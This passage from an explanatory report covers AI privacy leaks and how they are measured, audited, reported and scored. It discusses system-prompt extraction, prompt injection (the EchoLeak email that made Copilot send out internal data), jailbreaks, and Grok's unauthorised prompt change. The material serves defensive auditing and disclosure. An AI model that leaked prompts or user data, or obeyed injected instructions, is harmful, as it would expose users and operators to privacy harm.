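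Other information is harder to change. Fernando could get a new phone number, but he would have to tell everyone who uses the old one. A person whose home address has leaked would have to move to make it useless, and nobody can replace a diagnosis. Deleting the source means fewer new people get the information, but those who already have it can keep it. Petrini points out that Fernando can ask Google and OpenAI to remove his number, and that European data protection law gives the request some force because a phone number is personal data. But if the models are inventing the number, there may be no stored record to delete, and the companies would have to filter it out of the answers.

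Harm also depends on how much old material an operator keeps, since a single fault can expose all of it. Sidorkin notes that Gemini's users learned in 2024 that Google might store their conversations for up to three years, even if they asked Google to delete them.

A developer can block an ability again, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but a user who has already copied working attack code can run it without the model. The developer has even less control once outsiders have the weights, because they no longer have to come back to the developer to use the model. In 2023, in a leak that did not come through an interface, someone shared the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta had offered them to approved researchers. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies continued to circulate, including versions without safeguards.

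### The evidence on realised harm

Sidorkin concluded that the incidents mostly caused temporary privacy violations, damage to companies' reputations and disruption inside organisations. He found no record of substantial financial losses or extensive identity theft, and judged the risk to an average user modest.

He compiled the incidents company by company, mainly from press reports and the companies' own statements. He worked alone and does not say how he searched or what criteria he used to include cases. The latest incident is from February 2024. Some of the cases have little to do with AI systems' interfaces. At Anthropic, for example, a contractor emailed a file of customer names and account balances to the wrong person, and at Microsoft, researchers published a link that exposed 38 terabytes of internal data.

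The sample is also small. The review describes about eight main incidents. If these were a random sample and none led to serious financial loss, the true share of incidents that do could still be as high as 31%, since

(1 − 0.31)⁸ ≈ 0.05

which means that a sample of eight would miss such losses about one time in 20. The sample is not random, either, because it contains only incidents that someone noticed and reported.

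Part of Sidorkin's reassurance is now outdated. He wrote that AI leaks had exposed data in small pieces and affected a few hundred thousand users at most, but the misconfigured database behind Chat & Ask AI later left the messages of more than 25 million people accessible to outsiders.

The known harms to individuals are mostly intrusions like those experienced by Fernando and the Israeli developer whose phone number Gemini gave out. The evidence for violence is less direct. Futurism's test showed that a chatbot would reveal home addresses, and some people have used addresses from data brokers to attack others. But Sherman cites no case in which an attacker got the address from a chatbot.

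Such a case would be hard to recognise. Sidorkin acknowledges that a model may reveal information one answer at a time, whereas a stolen database tends to turn up online eventually. A stalker's victim rarely knows how he found her, and the police may have no reason to check his chatbot history. People may not report smaller intrusions because they put up with them or don't want attention. Fernando would not give his surname partly because he didn't want the problem to affect his work.

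The review is therefore reasonable evidence that no publicly known disaster had occurred by early 2024, but weak evidence that harm was rare.

### Whether exposure without financial loss is harm

Most of these injuries cost the victim little or no money, and American courts have often refused to recognize such injuries. *Privacy Harms* (Citron and Solove, 2022) describes a case in which the US Department of Labor improperly disclosed the social security numbers of people claiming benefits for black lung disease. The lead plaintiff said the worry had torn him to pieces. The Supreme Court ruled that he had to prove actual damages before he could collect the Privacy Act's minimum payment. It later ruled that emotional distress alone did not count as actual damages under that law.

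The law professors Citron and Solove argue that harm includes any setback that leaves people or society worse off. They divide privacy harms into seven types: physical, economic, reputational, psychological, autonomy, discrimination and relationship. Autonomy harms include losing control of one's information, as well as "chilling effects", in which people become afraid to do things they are entitled to do. By this account, someone who stops asking an assistant about their health after a leak has already been harmed. *Beyond the Legal Lens* (2025), which analysed people's own accounts of privacy incidents, found that this list was incomplete. For example, participants described a loss of psychological safety, which is not on the list.

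Citron and Solove give two main reasons why courts handle these cases badly. First, a leak may do very little harm to each person but affect millions of people, so the total harm is large while no single claim is worth the cost of a lawsuit. Second, nobody can know in advance what a recipient will do. A company that improperly receives someone's data might misuse it after the deadline for suing has passed, or never use it. Their earlier article on data breaches, *Risk and Anxiety*, likewise found that the question of harm had confounded the courts.

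The Supreme Court took a stricter view in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), about a credit agency whose files wrongly linked people to terrorism. It allowed claims only from people whose false information had gone to third parties, on the principle "No concrete harm, no standing" (quoted in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship). This rule means companies don't have to pay people whose files nobody saw. Citron and Solove acknowledge that small payments to millions of people can bankrupt a company for a wrong that doesn't merit it, and that lawyers often gain the most from such cases. One US credit-reporting law sets a minimum payment of $100 for wilful violations. Under a similar rule, the bill for the 25 million people in the Chat & Ask AI case would be $2.5 billion.

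They argue that the need to prove harm should depend on the purpose of the lawsuit. To compensate someone, a court has to know what that person lost, but to deter careless companies, it may need to know only that the company broke the law. Regulators can't provide enough deterrence on their own because they have limited staff. In one year, the US communications regulator received 47,704 complaints under a law on unwanted calls and issued 23 citations.

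Citron and Solove are persuasive about cases like Fernando's, since he is plainly worse off since strangers began contacting him. Their account is less convincing for someone whose chat log sat unread in an open storage bucket and who never heard about it. That person was at risk and the operator was at fault, but it seems odd to say the person has already been injured. A fine for the operator would suit that case better than a payment to each person.

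The *TransUnion* rule may be easier to meet when an assistant sends personal information directly to another user, because a third party has received it. The person whose information was sent would still have to prove the disclosure, and usually only the operator has the logs.

### When disclosure helps the public

Some disclosures let outsiders check what a company is doing. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) mentions a question about a baseball player's statistics. xAI said someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

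Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the change bypassed xAI's review process. The company promised stricter checks and round-the-clock monitoring, and said it would publish Grok's system prompts so the public could comment on every change. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some of its sources.

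xAI published these prompts voluntarily, but outsiders had previously obtained such information mainly through leaks. *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*, an article from The Verge, notes that xAI and Anthropic were among the only major companies it checked that made their prompts public. In 2023, users had extracted the prompt of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which included an instruction to keep its internal name, Sydney, secret. The Bing leak embarrassed Microsoft and exposed no user's data.

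A chatbot's prompt can show whether a company has told it to favour a political position, which matters to everyone who relies on its answers. The prompt can't show who wrote the instruction or why. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that xAI did not name the person or explain how they had changed the model. Grok's replies described an instruction in its prompt to treat the claim of white genocide as real and bring it into unrelated answers, but a model's account of its own instructions may be invented.

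Even after publication, xAI made prompt changes that it had to undo, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). A company could also publish one prompt and use another. Outsiders can check for this by comparing the published text with a copy they have extracted, which is an argument for tolerating some extraction. But a prompt shows only one way of steering a model. Anthropic's plan for weakening Fable 5's answers included changing the model's internal numbers, which no leaked prompt would have revealed.

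This kind of openness can harm operators and third parties. A small operator may lose most of its product when its prompt leaks, and a few of the prompts that Yang and colleagues extracted also contained personal details or passwords. Someone who extracts a prompt to check a company's conduct can't know beforehand what else it contains. They can limit what they publish to the relevant instruction, but readers then have to trust that they have not left out important context.

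The public interest in seeing a chatbot's prompt is strongest when the chatbot answers political questions for millions of people, and weak when it only plans travel. A large developer could avoid most of the conflict by moving passwords and personal details out of its prompt and publishing the rest. The argument for openness doesn't extend to leaks of private conversations or home addresses. Researchers can usually demonstrate the flaws behind those leaks with accounts of their own, as Parameter did with ChatGPT's shared links.

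## How leaks are found and confirmed

Parameter's researchers could be certain that ChatGPT had exposed private conversations because they had written those conversations themselves. Developers can use the same idea before release by planting a canary, a unique marker that nobody could guess, in the training data and measuring how well the finished model has memorised it.

### Planting secrets in the training data

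*The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) introduced this test. The developer takes a sentence such as "The random number is", completes it with a random value, adds it to the training data one or more times and trains the model as usual. Learning the random value can't help the model with anything else, so any trace of it in the model is memorisation.

Checking whether the model writes the number can miss a canary that it has memorised. In one experiment the canary was 281265017, but the model's most likely first digit after the opening words was 0, so someone who typed those words would probably have seen a different number. The researchers then calculated the probability of each of the billion possible nine-digit numbers. The canary ranked first and was about 15 times as probable as the runner-up, which differed from it by one digit.

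The exposure measure turns this ranking into a score in bits:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

For a nine-digit number, some possible results are:

| Rank of the canary | Exposure (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 |
| 1,000 | 19.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 |
| 500,000,000 | 1.0 |

Each additional bit of exposure halves the number of guesses needed by someone with access to the model's probabilities. If the model has learned nothing about the canary, the canary could be anywhere in the ranking, and its exposure will be 1 bit or less about half the time. The maximum exposure depends on how many secrets are possible. A four-digit PIN can't score above 13.3 bits even if the model has memorised it perfectly, so scores for different kinds of secret aren't directly comparable.

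Carlini and colleagues used the test on Smart Compose, a Gmail feature that suggests how to finish a sentence and that Google had trained on the emails of millions of people. They inserted canaries between one and 10,000 times into a training set of about a billion word sequences. Even 10,000 copies produced an exposure of only 10, which put the canary in roughly the top thousandth of possible phrases. That was far too low for their extraction methods to work. The model showed no measurable memorisation of the rarest canaries. But a translation model trained on 100,000 pairs of sentences completely memorised a canary that was inserted four times.

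A result therefore applies only to a particular model and way of training it. This makes the test useful for choosing between training methods. In one comparison, two sets of training settings produced almost equally accurate models, but one model memorised a canary much more strongly than the other. A developer who measured only accuracy would not have known which was safer.

Researchers still use the measure. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) applies it to fine-tuning, where ranking the possible secrets can reveal slight memorisation that doesn't appear in generated answers. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) applies it to models that predict people's movements, and notes that the measure has also influenced audits of commercial systems.

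A canary's low exposure doesn't show that the rest of the training data is safe from leaking. A real phone number may appear on many pages in different sentences, so a planted number that always appears in the same sentence is a poor test of whether the model will leak the real one. Canaries in the training data also can't be used to detect leaks from system prompts or customer databases.

### Testing for real documents

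A membership test is an attempt to determine whether a real document was in the training data. Du and colleagues reported that the simpler tests often do about as well as guessing. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) investigated whether the tests were too weak or the task was too hard.

One of the strongest known tests requires training many extra models for comparison. Each comparison model trains on a random half of a large collection of documents, so about half the models train on any one document. The tester records how well each model predicts that document and checks whether the model under investigation behaves more like those that trained on it or those that didn't. In one study using this test, researchers trained more than 4,000 models with up to about a billion weights, and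 normally used 128 for comparison.

The test's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen training document above a randomly chosen outside document. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect test 1. For models trained in the usual way, processing each document once, the score never reached 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million weights and 0.553 for the largest. In another experiment, going through half the data twice instead of all of it once raised the score from 0.620 to 0.744.

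The strong test therefore works, but not well enough to establish whether a particular document was in the training data. It is also impractical for a leading model, since few developers would train 128 more comparable models. Results from smaller models may not carry over to larger ones, because vulnerability didn't rise or fall steadily with size.

Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between how easily the membership test identified a document and how easily they could extract its text. One likely reason is that a model can learn a famous passage from quotations elsewhere. It may then recite the passage whether or not a particular document containing it was in the training data, so the membership test has little difference to detect. Conversely, training on an obscure document may slightly improve the model's predictions of its text without making that text extractable. A developer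 who ran only one of these tests could miss what the other would find.

### Testing accounts and blocked abilities

To check whether a system keeps customers' data separate, an auditor can open two accounts, put a different marker in each one's conversations, files and stored memories, and then try to retrieve each marker from the other account through search, connected tools, shared links and any other input the interface accepts. Green's experiments with encrypted reasoning used a similar method. Within a company, the auditor could put a false salary in a restricted spreadsheet and ask the assistant about it from the account of an employee who can't open the file. The auditor can also repeat the question from an account whose access has been withdrawn, because the assistant's search index may still contain a copy of the file.

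A marker that appears in the wrong account has certainly leaked. But audits that rely on markers can miss faults that occur only in unusual conditions. An audit on a test server with little traffic would probably have missed ChatGPT's 2023 cache fault, so auditors should also simulate heavy traffic, cancelled requests and errors.

Testing for blocked abilities usually involves red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a system to find its weaknesses. Red teams can miss rare failures because they can make only a limited number of attempts. If a request gets dangerous help once in 10,000 tries, a team that makes 1,000 tries has about a 90% chance of missing the problem, but a million tries by the public would produce about 100 dangerous answers.

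In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to estimate such risks from a small test. They measured each request's probability of success, even when it was tiny, rather than recording only whether the request succeeded. They found that the highest probability in a set of requests grows predictably as the set gets larger.

Suppose the most dangerous of 100 requests succeeds once in 10⁶ attempts, and the most dangerous of 1,000 succeeds once in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in requests, the most dangerous of 10,000 should succeed about once in 460 attempts, and the most dangerous of 100,000 about once in 60. The researchers' method fits this kind of trend to the ten highest success probabilities in the test.

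Researchers used 900 requests to predict the risk from 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. This is accurate enough to warn a developer that a model that leaks nothing in testing may still leak when it receives more requests. However, most of the experiments measured the probability of particular dangerous words, which is easier to calculate than the probability of a useful answer. The method also assumes that later requests will resemble the test requests, but a real attacker changes tactics after each failure.

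### Why most alarms can be false

After release, an operator can run a detector on every answer. Even a good detector will produce mostly false alarms if leaks are rare. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 contains a leak, and that the detector has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. In a million answers there will be 100 leaks and 999,900 innocent answers:

true alarms = 100 × 0.90 = 90

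false alarms = 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

share of alarms that are real = 90 ÷ (90 + 1,000) ≈ 8%

The operator could pass these 1,090 answers to a second detector. If it also catches 90% of leaks and wrongly flags 1% of answers without leaks, about 81 real alarms and 10 false ones will remain, so 89% will be real. The second detector will help much less if it makes the same mistakes as the first, such as taking invented addresses for real ones. Comparing the address with the operator's own records would be a better check, but the checking program would need access to all the records it was protecting.

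Random sampling is very unlikely to find the ten leaks that the first detector misses, because a sample of 1,000 unflagged answers would contain an average of 0.01 leaks. Inserting known secrets into test conversations and counting how many the detector catches is more practical.

Canaries cause few false alarms. An operator can put a random marker in the system prompt and in each confidential document, then search every outgoing message for them. There are about 95 quadrillion possible markers of 12 random letters, so a match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. If each document has a different marker, the operator can tell which one leaked. The operator can also add a fictitious customer with a working email address to the customer list. A message to that address shows that someone has used the list, even if the list leaked by a route the operator wasn't watching.

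Searching answers for a marker misses any leak that omits it, such as a summary, a translation or a copied paragraph. Filters that compare answers with protected text can miss reworded versions. Both methods, like judges that read only the text, will also miss a secret that affects only the model's choice of words.

### What logs show and what they cost

Access logs record which account requested which record and when. They are the best evidence of a fault in the application or database, because they don't depend on how the model worded its answer. If the log shows that a tool fetched one customer's order for another customer, the operator can investigate without waiting for a complaint. The log has to identify the customer as well as the tool, since one tool may fetch records for every customer. Access logs don't reveal memorised text or conclusions that the model drew from harmless records.

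Investigating a leak often requires the conversation itself, but stored conversations can leak too. Deleting them quickly limits the damage but can also destroy evidence. For example, an operator that deletes conversations after 30 days can't check a complaint about a conversation from six weeks ago.

Reviewing alarms also intrudes on users' privacy. In the example above, staff who checked every alarm from the first detector would read about 1,000 conversations with no leak to find 90 leaks.

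An operator can reduce the risk of storing old prompts by keeping hashes of them instead of the text. If someone later reports a suspicious passage, the operator hashes it and looks for a match. A single changed character prevents a match, so hashing many short, overlapping passages works better than hashing each prompt as a whole. But anyone who steals the hashes could recover a four-digit PIN by hashing every possible PIN and comparing the results. Including a secret key in the calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

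### Output that looked like another customer's prompt

Outsiders often notice leaks before the company does, as the Spanish engineer and Cybernews' researchers did. Users mainly find leaks that reach them in a form they can recognise. Journalists and researchers can search deliberately, but they usually have access only to the interface, so it is hard for them to tell whether private-looking text is real.

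hCaptcha's *Verifying Security Issues in Generative AI APIs* (2026) describes one such case. Researchers at hCaptcha, a security company, deliberately caused an error in Google's Gemini API and received what looked like another customer's prompt. It contained a Jupyter notebook, a document that combines program code with its results. This notebook analysed film reviews and even included a file path with somebody's username.

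The researchers had sent the model nothing about programming or machine learning, so their input gave it no obvious cue to invent this material. They also searched the web for distinctive parts of the text, in case the model had memorised a published notebook, and found no exact match.

However, the notebook contained mistakes that would have stopped a real program. It tried to load part of a software library that doesn't exist. It also reported results from a step that should have failed, and created a table that would have needed about 47 gigabytes of memory. hCaptcha points out that these mistakes don't prove the model invented the notebook. People edit notebooks after running them, paste in results from elsewhere and leave broken code in place.

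Google could not reproduce the fault and eventually concluded that the model might have hallucinated, or invented, the output. hCaptcha accepts that this is possible. The errors make invention somewhat more likely, as does the subject, because film reviews are a common exercise in programming courses and the model had probably trained on many similar notebooks. But Google's failure to reproduce the output is weak evidence of invention. A fault that mixed up two customers' requests might occur only when both arrived at the same moment, so repeating one of them would not recreate it.

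Google was in a much better position to settle the question. As hCaptcha notes, a provider can look for an error in its logs and check whether any customer had sent the same long, unusual text. A match with a prompt sent shortly before the error would be strong evidence of a leak. Finding no match in complete records would nearly rule out a leak of another customer's prompt. hCaptcha does not report whether Google made this check.

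Without such records, an outsider can try to recreate the fault between two accounts of their own by putting a marker in one and looking for it in the other. They can also ask the apparent owner whether the text is genuine, though this may mean showing a stranger private information. Format checks prove little. Payment card numbers end in a check digit, for example, but about one random number in ten will pass the check. Trying a leaked password would be more conclusive, but it could break the law and cause further harm, so it is safer to report the password to the service it belongs to.

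### What repetition can prove

Yang and colleagues tested 1,200 applications for leaked system prompts. When they couldn't get a developer's confirmation, they required the same content to appear in at least seven of ten repeats. Two researchers then reviewed the records separately, and both had to agree.

Checking for repetition excludes text that the model invents differently each time, but it can't prove that the text is real. A model may invent the same thing repeatedly, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with its joke about atoms. A travel assistant might similarly produce the same plausible instructions every time, whether or not they matched the real ones. The two reviewers could judge whether the answers agreed, but they couldn't see the original prompt either.

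A suspected prompt leak could be tested by sending the same request to the same model without the application's prompt. If the model produced similar text, the leak would be doubtful. Rewording the request several times would also help, since a real prompt should stay the same while an invented one may change. The companies' token counts provided a separate check on recovered reasoning.

The seven-in-ten rule can also reject real leaks. If a request reveals the true prompt half the time, the chance of seeing it at least seven times in ten is about 17%. Yang and colleagues tried various requests on each application, which gave them more chances to find one that revealed the prompt reliably. Their count may still include some invented prompts that were repeated consistently and omit some real prompts that were revealed inconsistently.

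### Where outsiders can report a leak

Once an outsider has evidence, the next difficulty is finding somebody who will accept it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 AI companies. They found that 36% had no channel for reporting security flaws and that only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The policies that did mention them differed a good deal in what they accepted:

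| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Extraction of the model | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (hidden or hostile instructions) | 10 | 4 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but companies seem most willing to accept reports of flaws that resemble ordinary security problems or threaten their own property. Google excluded jailbreaks on the grounds that they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. But a jailbreak can also harm people outside the session, such as the victims of an attack it makes easier. Excluding hallucinations is more reasonable, but a reporter like hCaptcha may then have to show that an output is real before the company, which has the best evidence, will investigate.

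OpenAI (2026) has since opened a Safety Bug Bounty, which pays outsiders for finding certain AI flaws. It covers outputs that reveal proprietary information about the company's reasoning methods, and attacks in which an outsider's text makes an assistant leak a user's data, if the attack works at least half the time. The programme still excludes jailbreaks, although OpenAI sometimes runs private competitions for them.

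The 50% requirement gives staff an attack they can reproduce and later use to test a fix. But it could exclude serious leaks. An attack that worked only 5% of the time would still expose about 50 people if someone emailed it to 1,000.

### The proposal for coordinated reporting

A flaw in one AI system often affects others. Green reported the weakness in encrypted reasoning to OpenAI and Anthropic, but later research found that Google's models were vulnerable too. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes a proposal from researchers at Stanford, MIT and other institutions for handling such shared flaws. At the time, people who found a flaw usually emailed the developer privately, often without result, or published it on social media. The researchers proposed a standard report form, protection for people who test systems in good faith, and a Disclosure Coordination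 Center that would tell every affected company about a flaw and track repairs.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends a similar arrangement in which organisations subscribe to reports on subjects that concern them. Meta, for instance, could receive every report about its Llama 3.3 model.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that their forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three systems let people report anonymously, and there was little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors. The researchers' own system, also called FLARE-AI, provides a standard form with six required fields and up to 30 in all. It produces a machine-readable report and suggests which organisations should receive it. The reporter decides where to send it, and the system doesn't keep a central copy by default because a collection of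 unrepaired flaws would attract attackers.

The system is less advanced at delivering reports. When it launched on 1 July 2026, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, described it as a demonstration that could send reports to only a few organisations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped design it, but that doesn't commit them to sharing what they receive. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs.

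Legal protection for researchers has also improved but remains incomplete. Many companies' terms forbid testing that could find leaks, so a researcher risks a lawsuit or a closed account. SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) reports that in January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, launched a standard set of protections for good-faith AI research. According to CyberScoop, this builds on a US Justice Department decision four years earlier to stop seeking criminal charges for good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. HackerOne's protections apply only when a company chooses to offer them, so researchers still have to check each company's terms before testing its system.

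## How the severity of a leak is assessed

A company that accepts a report of a leak must decide how quickly to fix it and whom to tell. Security teams usually start with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains the system. Many companies still use version 3.1, whose base score comes from a short formula.

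### The CVSS formula

The formula adds a number for how easily someone can use the flaw to a number for the damage. The first number is

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

Suppose a chatbot reveals hidden text to anyone who sends it the right message over the internet. The attack needs no unusual conditions, no login and no action by another person, so each factor takes its highest value:

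8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.887

The damage depends on the loss of confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A), or in other words on whether an attacker can read data, alter it or make the system unusable:

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

A pure leak affects only confidentiality, so I and A are zero and the impact is 6.42 × C. CVSS allows three values of C, which are 0.56 for a high loss, 0.22 for a low one and zero for none. It rounds the total up to the next tenth:

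high loss: 3.887 + 3.595 = 7.482, which becomes 7.5

low loss: 3.887 + 1.412 = 5.299, which becomes 5.3

CVSS labels scores from 7.0 to 8.9 "high" and scores from 4.0 to 6.9 "medium". If the impact is zero, the whole score is zero, however easy the attack. Small judgements can also change the score. For an easy remote attack that only exposes information, deciding that the attacker needs an ordinary user account lowers the score from 7.5 to 6.5 if the loss of confidentiality is high, and from 5.3 to 4.3 if it is low.

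### Why the score depends on the leaked text

CVSS rates a loss of confidentiality as high if the attacker gets everything the affected component holds, or if the part they get causes direct and serious harm, as an administrator's password would. It rates the loss as low if the attacker gets some restricted information that causes no such harm.

This is why leaked system prompts can't all be given the same score. Every prompt that Yang and colleagues extracted contained operating rules, but only about 17 also contained access secrets. A prompt with only rules would score 5.3, while one that also contained a password to the customer database would score 7.5. The travel planner's mapping key is harder to score, and careful assessors could reasonably disagree about it, because it let strangers use a service at the developer's expense but didn't give them access to anyone's records.

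An assessor has to read the leaked text before scoring the leak, and the score can become outdated. If a developer adds a password to a prompt that already leaks, the severity rises from medium to high even though the flaw hasn't changed.

Version 4.0 of CVSS, published in 2023, replaced the formula with a table of scores that experts had ranked. The same two leaks score 8.7 and 6.9 under this version and stay in the same bands. Version 4.0 also separates harm to the vulnerable system from harm to other systems that the flaw affects, and FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* includes human safety in the second category. An assessor can lower the score if nobody has exploited the flaw or published a way to do so.

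The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, by the CVSS SIG, the group within FIRST that develops the system, explains that a base score describes the worst case, regardless of where the software is installed. The group strongly recommends adjusting the score for current threats and for where the software runs. For example, if a clinic and a cinema use the same leaky assistant, the clinic should give the leak a higher score.

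### What CVSS leaves out

CVSS suits flaws that work every time, but many leaks from language models are a matter of chance. The closest thing CVSS 3.1 has to a success rate is attack complexity, which can only be low or high. Treating an unreliable leak as highly complex reduces the 7.5 to 5.9. It does so whether the attack works once in 20 attempts or once in 10,000, although the difference is enormous for someone who can make 100 attempts:

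1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

Inferred information fits no better. In the experiment with an assistant's memories, a classifier flagged about 64% of the memories that were in the context and 32% of those that weren't. Suppose an employer thought there was a 10% chance that an employee's assistant held a memory about adoption. A flag would raise that to

(0.10 × 0.64) ÷ (0.10 × 0.64 + 0.90 × 0.32) ≈ 18%

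The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates how much information an attacker gets from a leak, but not how sure the attacker can be that it is correct. For example, a leak may give an employer evidence for a private claim about someone, even though the claim is still probably false. CVSS also arguably gives a score of zero when a model works out where someone lives from public posts, because no component has lost restricted data.

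A jailbreak can score zero under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), even if it helps someone attack a hospital, because it doesn't expose, alter or disable anything in the AI system itself. CVSS version 4.0 allows an assessor to count harm to other systems, but the attacker still has to carry out a separate attack to cause that harm. CVSS also has no field for the number of people affected, so a high loss of confidentiality gets the same value for 60 customers as for 25 million.

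Security teams had found weaknesses in CVSS long before they applied it to AI. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites research which found that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. It also reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS and now uses SSVC, a decision method that considers factors such as whether attackers are already using a flaw. These criticisms concern which flaws to repair first, so CVSS may still be useful for describing how much damage a flaw could do.

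OWASP is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Resilient Cyber, whose author is a founding member of the project, describes version 0.8 as a numerical system that focuses initially on agents and also incorporates SSVC. It accounts for features that CVSS was not designed for, such as how freely an agent can act and which tools it can use. That should help distinguish a chatbot that can only talk from an assistant that can send email. It is less useful for assessing a chatbot with no tools whose answers let a reader infer a secret.

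Microsoft's severity classification for AI flaws addresses inference more directly, with a category for information that someone infers by using the model, such as whether a record was in the training data. The rating depends on how sensitive the information is. Microsoft rates data exposed by an ordinary storage fault under its existing rules. According to Kumari, in *Explained*, Microsoft recommends judging a jailbreak incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access or automated actions, and not by the technique alone. The same jailbreak can therefore be trivial in one product and serious in another.

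### How companies rate leaks in practice

Yang and colleagues reported the leaked system prompts to all six platforms. Alibaba and Baidu classified the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities and paid rewards. The other four acknowledged the reports but did not formally rate the leaks. The researchers quote OpenAI's public policy, in which the company explains that "model safety issues do not fit well within a bug bounty program" because they aren't separate bugs that engineers can fix directly.

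Anthropic does not regard disclosing Claude's system prompt as a cybersecurity risk. The company publishes its own prompts, so extracting one reveals nothing it meant to withhold. This reasoning doesn't cover an operator that builds a product on Claude and wants to keep its own prompt private.

Even two assessors using CVSS can disagree about one well-documented flaw. EchoLeak, the flaw that let an email direct Microsoft 365 Copilot to send out internal data, received a score of 9.3 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. The government database treated it as a plain loss of confidentiality, which gives the same 7.5 as the first example above. Microsoft also counted a limited loss of integrity, and judged that the damage extended beyond the vulnerable component. In that situation CVSS 3.1 uses a different impact formula, which gives 4.717 here, and multiplies the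 total by 1.08:

1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887) = 9.29, which becomes 9.3

The higher score moves EchoLeak from "high" to "critical". Microsoft's choice seems better, because an email to one employee could draw in documents from other parts of the company. But Microsoft and the database both scored the attack as requiring no user action, although the employee had to ask Copilot a question before it would retrieve the email. Counting that question as user interaction would reduce Microsoft's score from 9.3 to 8.2 and the database's from 7.5 to 6.5.

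Bounty programmes use other measures again. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a formula for scoring jailbreaks from 0 to 10:

score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV is the share of tested companies whose models the technique works on, and BM is the share of tested models. RT measures how well the technique adapts to different subjects, and FD how dangerous the resulting answers are. Suppose a technique gets full marks for adaptability and danger, but works on only one company out of five and one model out of ten. Its score is

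10 × (0.25 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.3) = 6.65

A technique that works on every model but gets only half marks for adaptability and danger scores 7.0. This scoring makes sense for a programme that looks for weaknesses across the industry, but it would be a poor guide for a government worried about one exceptionally capable model.

Intigriti, another bounty platform, uses CVSS for ordinary security flaws but rates AI safety findings by their outcome. It agrees a severity table with each customer, based on the type of harm, who is affected, how exposed the system is and the worst case for that customer. A crude jailbreak with a harmful result can therefore earn a larger bounty than an ingenious one whose output the customer doesn't care about. The weakness of this approach is that it measures severity by harm to the customer, so leaking a stranger's address is rated as minor unless it also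 brings the customer a fine or bad publicity.

Programmes also differ in whether they accept reports of jailbreaks. Anthropic's new programme on HackerOne accepts reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks. El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026) treats this as a sign that companies have begun to take jailbreaks as seriously as security researchers long have.

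### Four criteria for jailbreaks

The severity scale that Anthropic began drafting with other companies after the Fable 5 dispute should help developers decide which jailbreaks to fix first and governments decide when to act. The proposal of 30 June has four criteria:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models.
- **Breadth** is the number of different offensive tasks for which the same technique works.
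- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can find or obtain the technique.

A fuller draft, which Anthropic published after Fable 5 returned, adds the scores to place a jailbreak on the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

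Adding scores makes sense on such a scale if each extra point multiplies the danger, because adding points is then equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. The expected damage from a jailbreak is roughly the extra harm each user can do multiplied by the number of people able to use it, so a technique that lets many people do moderate harm can be as serious as one that lets a few do great harm.

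The same reasoning explains the exception for jailbreaks with zero capability gain. Scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is, because an attack that adds nothing to what people can already do adds nothing no matter how many people use it.

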